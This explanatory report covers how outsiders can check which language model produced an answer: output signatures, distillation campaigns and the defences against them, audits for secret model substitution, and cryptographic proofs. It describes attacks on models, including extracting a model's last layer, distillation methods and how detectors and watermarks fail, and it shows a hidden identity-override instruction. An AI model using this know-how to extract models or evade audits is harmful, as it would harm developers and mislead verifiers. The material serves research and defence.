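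One full set of log-probabilities is enough to check an output against a known ellipse. In tests on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, the model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The check could also distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

Forging the signature is much harder, because the only known way is to work out the ellipse first. Mapping the image takes about *d* outputs, but the ellipse takes about *d*²/2. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for Babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4-turbo. The time needed to then fit an ellipse to the results grows with *d*⁶. A rough extrapolation from small models put that time at thousands of years for the model with 70 billion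 weights.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the log-probabilities against the ellipse. The third party would need only the model's last layer, so the provider would keep almost all of the model private. A dishonest user might still save genuine outputs and splice them into an invented conversation. The scheme also needs log-probabilities, so it would not work with a service that withholds them, as Google does for its Gemini 3 models.

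Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, describe a newer kind of signature that uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A model can't produce every order. With seven tokens and a width of 3, for example, a randomly chosen last layer allowed only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, and for a real vocabulary the share is vanishingly small. The verifier takes some rankings from the API and calculates whether a candidate last layer could have produced them.

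This would let someone check whether a supposedly leaked model file is genuine, as long as the real model's API supplies rankings. But the signature is fragile. One more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, made every full ranking in the test impossible. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, also changes the signature, so the test would probably have rejected Mistral's leaked Miqu model, which was quantised.

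Finlayson and colleagues proved that finding another last layer with the same set of rankings is NP-hard, a class of notoriously difficult problems. The proof covers the worst case, and the typical case might be easier. When they tried it on a small random matrix, they usually failed to match more than 50 rankings at once. The few matrices that did fit 48 rankings could not produce any of the 2,000 others they tried.

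However, with enough complete rankings, the researchers approximately recovered Pythia-70M's last layer, but not closely enough to forge the signature. This weakens one of the defences Carlini and colleagues had suggested, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, because a customer who repeatedly bans the top token and asks again will eventually learn the whole ranking.

A provider can limit what an attacker recovers by returning only the first *k* tokens of each ranking. For Pythia-70M, a list of between about 370 and 16,000 tokens was long enough to identify the model but too short to yield a useful copy of its last layer. As a cautious rule, Finlayson and colleagues suggest setting *k* equal to the model's width, which reveals the width but protects the weights. For Olmo 3 8B that would be 4,096 tokens, and they needed 2,481 to distinguish it from its own fine-tuned version.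 OpenAI's API returned five tokens when Carlini's team attacked it, so a provider that wanted to offer this kind of proof would have to return much longer lists.

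## Imitating a model by training on its answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Customers who can't work out a language model's weights can still imitate the model by distillation. Distillation needs only the text that every customer receives, so it works even on services that return no probabilities. Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of using it to imitate Claude and other American models on a huge scale.

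### How answers train an imitator

The imitator, or student, is usually an existing model that the attacker trains further. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six attacks on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights as the student. The simplest attack, SeqKD, has three steps:

1. The attacker collects questions. Liu and colleagues assembled 100,000, of which 80% came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public datasets on subjects such as mathematics and science.
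2. The attacker sends questions to the victim (1,000 in the main tests) and saves the answers.
3. A training program gives the student each question and adjusts the student's weights to make the victim's answer more probable.

If *q* is the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the victim's answer, the program tries to reduce the loss

−ln p(y₁ | q) − ln p(y₂ | q, y₁) − ln p(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) − …

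Each *p* is the probability that the student gives to the victim's next token. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

The other five attacks change the questions or the training:

| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The victim's full answers | 61.1% | 0.34 |
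| Model Leeching | Only the solution, without the rest of the response | 61.1% | 0.07 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to templated and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.35 |
| LoRD | The victim's answers and the student's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.29 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, with the victim's marked as better | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| GAD | A second network that tries to tell the two models' answers apart | 55.8% | 0.15 |

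Accuracy is the average over six public tests. Similarity compares the two models' answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts would score about 0. Model Leeching solved as many problems as SeqKD, but its answers hardly resembled the victim's.

More queries did not necessarily help. With SeqKD, accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, while similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.14 as the student became repetitive. Liu and colleagues give no score for the student before training, so these results don't show how much it learned from the victim. The flat scores suggest it could already do most of what the tests required. A company that trains a much larger model on millions of answers may get very different results.

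An imitator has its own weights, and training pushes it towards the victim's answers only on the questions the attacker asked. If one input in a million triggers a fault in the victim, the attacker probably didn't try that input, so the imitator may lack the fault, and it may have others. A verifier therefore can't use an imitator as a reference copy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that a student model trained on another model's answers may also lack the original's safety measures. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation from a leading model could help a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects.

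That may be because general reasoning helps with almost any task. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A student model trained on the chain of thought can imitate every step of the solution to a hard problem, instead of having to work out the steps from the answer alone. Anthropic's API withholds the raw text of this reasoning, and several of the campaigns tried to obtain it.

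### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed distillation campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, in a letter to two US senators, the company accused Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude (Avcioglu, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, 2026). In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

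| Reported | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | As above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
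| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu | June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

By comparison, a case that Google reported involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The two Alibaba counts overlap. If the June letter included everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million exchanges must have followed in the next eight weeks, or more than 2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day until then. Either the campaign grew sharply or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

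Some of the exchanges may not have been training examples. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Those customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi, but got Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training, and that DeepSeek did much the same.

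Anthropic explains some of its reasons for blaming particular companies. In the February cases, it compared internet addresses, request metadata and the systems that sent the requests. Sometimes other companies had seen the same activity. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

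These details make the accusations more credible than the totals alone would. But the public can't examine the logs, and requests could be attributed to the wrong company because companies share the services that resell access. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it has cited the campaigns in arguing for tighter limits on Chinese companies' access to American computing power.

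### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named six companies and wrote that they had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

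| Company | Period | Models the agencies list as sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 |
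| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; five versions of GPT-5, up to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

As immediate steps, the agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use; subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers; and share what they find with other developers and cloud companies.

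Some of the dates in the advisory can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek used the twelve models listed for it to train V3 and R1. But only two of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight came out later, from Claude 3.7 in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The other two are listed as GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano, but OpenAI never released models with those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

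DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those later versions. The dates still don't fit, because the period the agencies give ends in mid-2025, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 came out later.

The entries for other companies have similar problems. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed sources. Again, a later version might explain this. Moonshot's list includes the same model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without OpenAI's API.

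The claim that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 drew the most attention. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most six and a half weeks to use the data. That might be enough for a final round of fine-tuning, but hardly for the main training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

Anthropic's September report doesn't support this claim either. It describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable. Based on Infobae's account, this appears to have been an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's defences were too strong. The agencies may have other evidence about Moonshot, but they did not publish it.

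The agencies also assert that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of queries doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the answers from the American models, and the agencies report no such test. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

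These errors don't mean the campaigns never happened, since Anthropic drew on its own records. But the advisory alone can't establish which American model helped train which Chinese one.

Researchers have also looked for traces of distillation in the finished models. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers. This would be expected if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, but a model could also pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the internet. The result also doesn't show which Claude model the text came from or how Moonshot got it.

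### The replies, and what counts as ordinary practice

Moonshot denied the accusations about K3 in July, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN report. It declined to comment after the September advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP reporters, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

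The Chinese government replied at more length. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson, who called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, objected that the advisory offered no evidence. The objection is fair for the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which contain no logs, sample exchanges or counts of accounts.

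Some independent researchers were sceptical too. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies have also distilled one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models targeted by the Chinese campaigns.

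The disagreement is about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through false identities and stolen payment cards. If so, they broke its terms and probably some laws, even if distillation itself is acceptable. The commerce ministry's defence of the technique, as Xinhua reports it, does not address how the companies got access. But a customer who pays under their own name and trains a model on the answers may have broken only a contract, and calling that theft is much more contentious.

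### Detecting the traffic

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, with a 72-billion-weight Qwen model as the victim and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model as the student. Three of the defences (MMD, PRADA and SEAT) examine incoming questions. MMD, for example, turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how much a batch of 50 questions differs from ordinary traffic. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than it was for 95% of the honest batches used to set the threshold.

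MMD and SEAT detected all 20 batches of the QEDKS attack, which builds nearly all its questions from templates and follow-ups. MMD detected no batches of SeqKD, whose questions come mostly from real conversations, and SEAT detected one. PRADA detected one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches, and it falsely flagged one of four honest batches.

Four honest batches are too few to show how often these detectors would wrongly flag ordinary customers. MMD and SEAT flagged none of the four, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would do the same one time in sixteen. Even a low error rate matters on a large service. If a provider has a million honest accounts and 1,000 distillers, a detector that catches every distiller and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 11,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are honest.

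Anthropic looks beyond a single batch of questions for accounts that act together and for similar prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies also suggest watching for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limit soon after opening.

A serious verifier's traffic may look just like a distillation campaign's. Looking for a one-in-a-million fault takes about 3 million queries, roughly as many as Alibaba sent on its busiest day, and the verifier's program would probably use templates and run without a break. A provider that blocks such traffic also blocks the test, unless the verifier has arranged it in advance.

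Detection can also intrude on customers' privacy. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones without telling its users. The company withdrew the measure after a researcher discovered it.

### Altering the answers

Three other defences in the benchmark try to make answers less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the service picks each token. Normally the chance of picking token *t* depends on its probability p(t) and on the temperature τ, a setting that controls randomness. ADS makes it proportional to

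p(t)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ(t)).

Here Δ(t) estimates how much worse a student model would become by training on token t, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know the real student, so it calculates Δ with a stand-in model. If two tokens are equally probable and λΔ is 0.7 higher for one of them, the service picks that one about twice as often.

DOGe instead retrains the last layer of the model to produce answers that are harder to learn from. With Trace Rewriting, a language model rewrites each answer before the customer receives it. Liu and colleagues trained students on ordinary and altered answers to the same questions, with these results for accuracy:

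| Attack | Ordinary answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the defence. The tests could not show much protection against close imitation, because even students trained on undefended answers gave answers that had little in common with the victim's (similarity scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.14).

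Liu and colleagues also did not measure whether the altered answers were worse for honest customers. ADS, for example, sometimes picks a token to which the model gave a lower probability, even when the customer only wants an answer. A provider can spare most customers by altering answers only for suspects, but any customer it wrongly suspects then gets worse answers without knowing why.

### Marking the answers

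A provider can also try to prove afterwards that someone trained on its answers. Three methods in the benchmark hide a statistical pattern in the text that a student is meant to pick up in training, but none worked reliably. One of them, Radioactivity, reports the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance. This was about 1 in 40 million for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers, but it was almost the same for a student trained on unmarked answers, so the test would have wrongly indicated that the second student had trained on marked text.

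Liu and colleagues also tested students trained on reworded answers. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the Radioactivity signal but also lowered the student's accuracy by about 9 points. The signal was weak even without rewording, so this result is poor evidence of how well a reliable mark would survive.

The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no mark. It gives the victim and a suspect model the same 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers match. The three imitators matched the victim's answers on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions, while four models that had not trained on those answers matched on between 28% and 71%. The 71% score came from a smaller Qwen model by the victim's developer, so the test would have implicated the wrong model.

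### What secret changes do to a verifier's results

According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers limit the depth of the reasoning a suspect receives, vary the style of answers, or switch the suspect to a weaker model without saying so. They also mention adding controlled noise to answers, which can make the model less accurate.

A verifier whom the provider mistakes for a distiller would then measure the wrong thing. Suppose the advertised model gets 80% of a test right and the weaker one gets 60%. If the provider secretly sends 30% of the verifier's questions to the weaker model, the expected score is

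0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%.

The verifier can't tell from this score whether the model has got worse, the provider is cheating its customers, or a detector was wrong. Repeating the test won't help if the provider treats the new questions the same way.

The mistake could be more serious on a safety test. If the weaker model can't give dangerous instructions, the verifier may conclude that the service is safe, even though other customers still get the stronger model.

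The agencies recommend that a provider tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes a model in response to distillation. This would protect evaluators who have registered with the provider. But some verifiers test anonymously because a provider could treat a known evaluator better than its ordinary customers. The provider can't warn verifiers it hasn't identified.

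## Testing from outside whether a service runs the model it names

A provider that secretly switches suspected distillers to a weaker model is practising model substitution, which means naming one model and serving another. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues describe the likely replacements: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised or fine-tuned version of the advertised model, or an unrelated model. Providers usually do this to save money, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights is much cheaper to run than one with 405 billion. A provider might also move requests to a less busy model when demand is high, without meaning to cheat anyone.

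Substitution can be partial. If the provider sends a share ρ of requests to the substitute, the probability that prompt *x* gets answer *y* is

P(y | x) = (1 − ρ) × P_named(y | x) + ρ × P_substitute(y | x).

For an honest provider, ρ is zero, and the verifier has to test this from a limited number of answers. A smaller ρ saves a dishonest provider less money but is harder to detect.

Researchers have tested commercial services for unannounced changes since at least 2023, when they ran the prime-number test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared services' output with text from reference models. In 2025 Moonshot checked other companies' versions of its open-weight model Kimi K2. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference on a rough measure of tool use. Either bugs or cheating could explain such results.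 But *API-TAIL* cites two studies from 2026 that document API resellers and gateways making deceptive claims about models.

### Tests that use only the text

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open models 500 times each. The answers could identify a model's family and developer, but direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also override the name with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which usually worked on other companies' models.

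Another approach is to train a classifier on the writing styles of different models. In earlier research, classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time, and told larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their quantised versions with the same method, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

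A verifier can also compare two batches of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy. The test that Gao and colleagues used, maximum mean discrepancy, can measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy share 20 tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from each shares only 14. The discrepancy is

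20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12,

whereas it would be about zero if one model had written everything. To find out whether 12 could be chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two batches and recalculates.

This test detected some quantised models when they answered every request. When the quantised version wrote only 20% of the answers and the named model wrote the rest, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate for an honest provider. Differences in serving software can also produce a large discrepancy even when the provider runs the model it names.

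Benchmark scores are good at detecting a crude substitution, because a much weaker model scores noticeably lower, but they are little use for detecting quantisation. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, while the 8-bit version of Gemma 2 did slightly better than the original. A provider can also recognise the questions of a public benchmark and send only those to the real model. If a provider doesn't disclose its temperature setting, it can blame a poor score on the setting.

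Checking whether a service's answers are identical to a trusted copy's is unreliable, even when both always choose the likeliest token to remove randomness. A single rounding difference can change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. Cai and colleagues tried this check with two open models on 100 prompts, and the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

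### Log-probabilities and attested hardware

Log-probabilities are much more informative than text because they change whenever the weights do. If a service reports −0.22 for a token where the trusted copy gives −0.51, the verifier can notice the difference without collecting thousands of answers. Cai and colleagues judged this the strongest software test they examined, although the values also vary slightly with the type of GPU and the program running the model.

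The main obstacle is that the provider has to supply the log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A dishonest provider could stop offering them, or detect an audit and return correct ones only then. The signatures that Finlayson's team found in models' outputs have the same weakness.

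Attested hardware, the technology behind Google's sealed Gemini servers, allows the model to be checked without relying on its answers. The processor signs a statement of which program started, and that program checks the hash of the weights it loads. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 GPU running a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, protected mode reduced total output by less than 3% but increased the wait for the first token of each answer by 16%.

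For this to work, the provider has to buy suitable machines and publish its serving program so that others can inspect it. The weights can stay private. Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the hash shows only that the provider loads the same file each time under the same name. The verifier also has to trust the chips, even though the provider being checked keeps the machines in its own data centre and could attempt a physical attack like TEE.fail.

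### Counting odd answers

A verifier who has only text can still detect partial substitution by counting answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. Suppose that one answer in 100 from the true model looks atypical in this sense, and so do half of a substitute's answers. The verifier sends 200 requests. An honest service should return about 2 atypical answers. If the provider substitutes 10% of the answers, the expected number is

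180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.5 = 11.8.

An alarm set at six or more would flag an honest provider about 2% of the time and the dishonest one about 98% of the time. A provider that substitutes at a rate of only 1% is much harder to catch, because the expected number is 3 and the same test would flag it about 8% of the time. Detecting it 98% of the time, with the same risk of a false alarm, would take roughly 8,600 requests.

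The example assumes that the verifier knows how often an honest service produces atypical answers, but that rate varies between providers. Honest providers choose different temperatures, and some exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, often without telling anyone. If one honest provider used a higher temperature, so that 5% of its answers looked atypical, a verifier with an alarm threshold of six atypical answers would falsely accuse it 94% of the time. Raising the threshold to 18 would protect this provider, but the verifier would then catch the 10% substitution only about 5% of the time.

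*API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, offers a way round this. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that don't fit with the others. The method therefore removes the common shift before it counts, in three steps:

1. *Score each answer.* The verifier runs the text through a copy of the named model and records how surprising each token is, which is −ln p for a token with probability *p*. The score is z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. The model's own probabilities determine the expected surprise and the standard deviation.
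2. *Align the temperature.* The verifier recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero. The whole batch gets the same temperature.
3. *Count what is left.* The verifier counts the answers whose score is still above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than the threshold allows.

If a model always chooses between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a 100-token answer should contain about 10 unlikely tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 20 has a score of (20 − 10)/3 ≈ 3.3, so it counts as atypical.

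Suppose an honest provider runs this model at a temperature of 1.27. The unlikely token's probability rises to 0.15, and most answers get a positive score. Step 2 finds this temperature, at which an answer should contain about 15 unlikely tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The answer with 20 then scores 1.4, but a substitute's answer with 35 still scores 5.6. If substitutes wrote only a few of the answers, they would have little effect on the temperature chosen for the batch.

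An honest service's answers can differ from the verifier's for reasons other than temperature, so the verifier also needs a threshold that tolerates some atypical answers. They use their own copy of the model to generate answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including several penalties and numerical formats, and simulate 2,000 audits of an honest service for each. For each configuration, they find the number of atypical answers that no more than 5% of these audits exceed, then use the highest of these numbers as the threshold. In the paper's experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 atypical answers out of 200.

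### Results on real services

The TokenRhythm team tested 26 services that it had classed as honest based on their documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. Seventeen offered Qwen3.8-27B and nine offered Gemma-4-31B-it. The team requested answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and answers of up to 400 tokens at each provider's usual settings. The test's false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9% on any service.

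To measure detection, they mixed real answers from the substitutes with answers they generated from the named model. These are the chances of catching 10% substitution with 200 requests:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
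| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 settings, the chance of detecting a substitute was at least 69%. At the same risk of false alarms, two older tests, one of them based on maximum mean discrepancy, detected none of the main substitutes in short answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so a customer could easily afford to repeat it.

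The previous version of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. More requests usually helped. With long answers from the other provider, doubling the requests to 400 raised detection of Qwen3.6-27B from 69% to 93%. But with long answers from the developer's own platform, detection of that model never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. Both services offered the same model, so how a provider serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it chooses.

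The method needed both of its allowances for honest variation. With the temperature fixed at 1, the test detected nothing in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. Without penalties for reusing words among the plausible configurations, the short-answer test would have flagged the developer's own Qwen3.8-27B service 27% of the time. That service appears to apply such a penalty, which an outsider might not think to include.

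A failed audit doesn't prove that the provider used another model. One Qwen service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A pass doesn't rule out quantisation either, because services that used 4-bit weights nearly always passed when answers were short. The researchers made the dishonest mixtures themselves, so the results show how well the test could work but not how many providers cheat.

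### Who has a reference copy

API-TAIL needs the full weights to get the probability of every possible token. Scoring answers with only the top 20 tokens at each position, as some APIs provide, reduced detection of Qwen3.6-27B in long answers from 69% to 8%. Log-probability checks also need a reference to compare with.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma as a reference copy. For Claude or GPT, only the developer and any partners it has trusted with the weights can run one.

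A reseller's customers who lack the weights can instead buy answers from the developer's own API and compare them with the reseller's, using a test such as maximum mean discrepancy. This might reveal that the reseller is cheating, but not that the developer is, because the developer supplies the reference answers. A customer can also compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This shows whether something has changed, but the service may have run the wrong model from the start.

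### Recomputing an answer

With a reference copy and some cooperation from the provider, a verifier can check individual tokens. Karvonen and colleagues explain why generating the answer again is not a reliable check. In an experiment they cite, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the program always chose the most likely token. Special software can make the results identical, but only if the verifier and the provider use the same program and hardware.

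Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by having the verifier run the finished answer through the reference copy with the provider's seed, the same technique Rinberg and colleagues use to look for stolen weights. At each position, the copy starts from the tokens the provider actually returned, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons.

Many serving programs use the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, add it to the token's logit and pick the highest total. Suppose the named model gives token A a logit of 2.0 and token B 1.5, and the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so a server running that model should return B. If it returns A, the token's score is the gap between the totals, 0.3. Rounding can explain an occasional small gap, but not large gaps throughout an answer.

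More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The test distinguished 4-bit weights from the original weights almost perfectly using 300 tokens. Distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 took a few thousand tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, and was harder with a Qwen model when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs.

Recomputation adds no overhead for the provider, but it does require the provider to use an agreed seed. Customers of open-weight models can make the seed unnecessary by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices.

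Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with the answer. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit weights. But a dishonest provider could generate the text with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over it to obtain the right activations, so the seeded test is better evidence of which model generated the text. This workaround could still save the provider money, because running the expensive model over existing text is usually faster than generating the text with it.

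### Proving an answer without showing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove facts about a computation without revealing the secret numbers in it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It can then attach a proof to an answer, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof without the model.

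Such a proof represents the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations linking the weights, the prompt and the output. It tests random combinations of these equations, because a verifier would gain little by checking them one by one. Suppose two equations are wrong by e₁ and e₂. If the multipliers r₁ and r₂ are chosen at random from a huge range, the combined error r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ is almost never zero unless e₁ and e₂ both are. A few combined tests can therefore replace checking every equation separately. Further cryptography ensures that the equations use the committed weights and keeps those weights hidden.

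FlashProve's test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

- Creating the commitment takes 39 minutes, and it then covers about 16 million requests.
- One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, which is between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.
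- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

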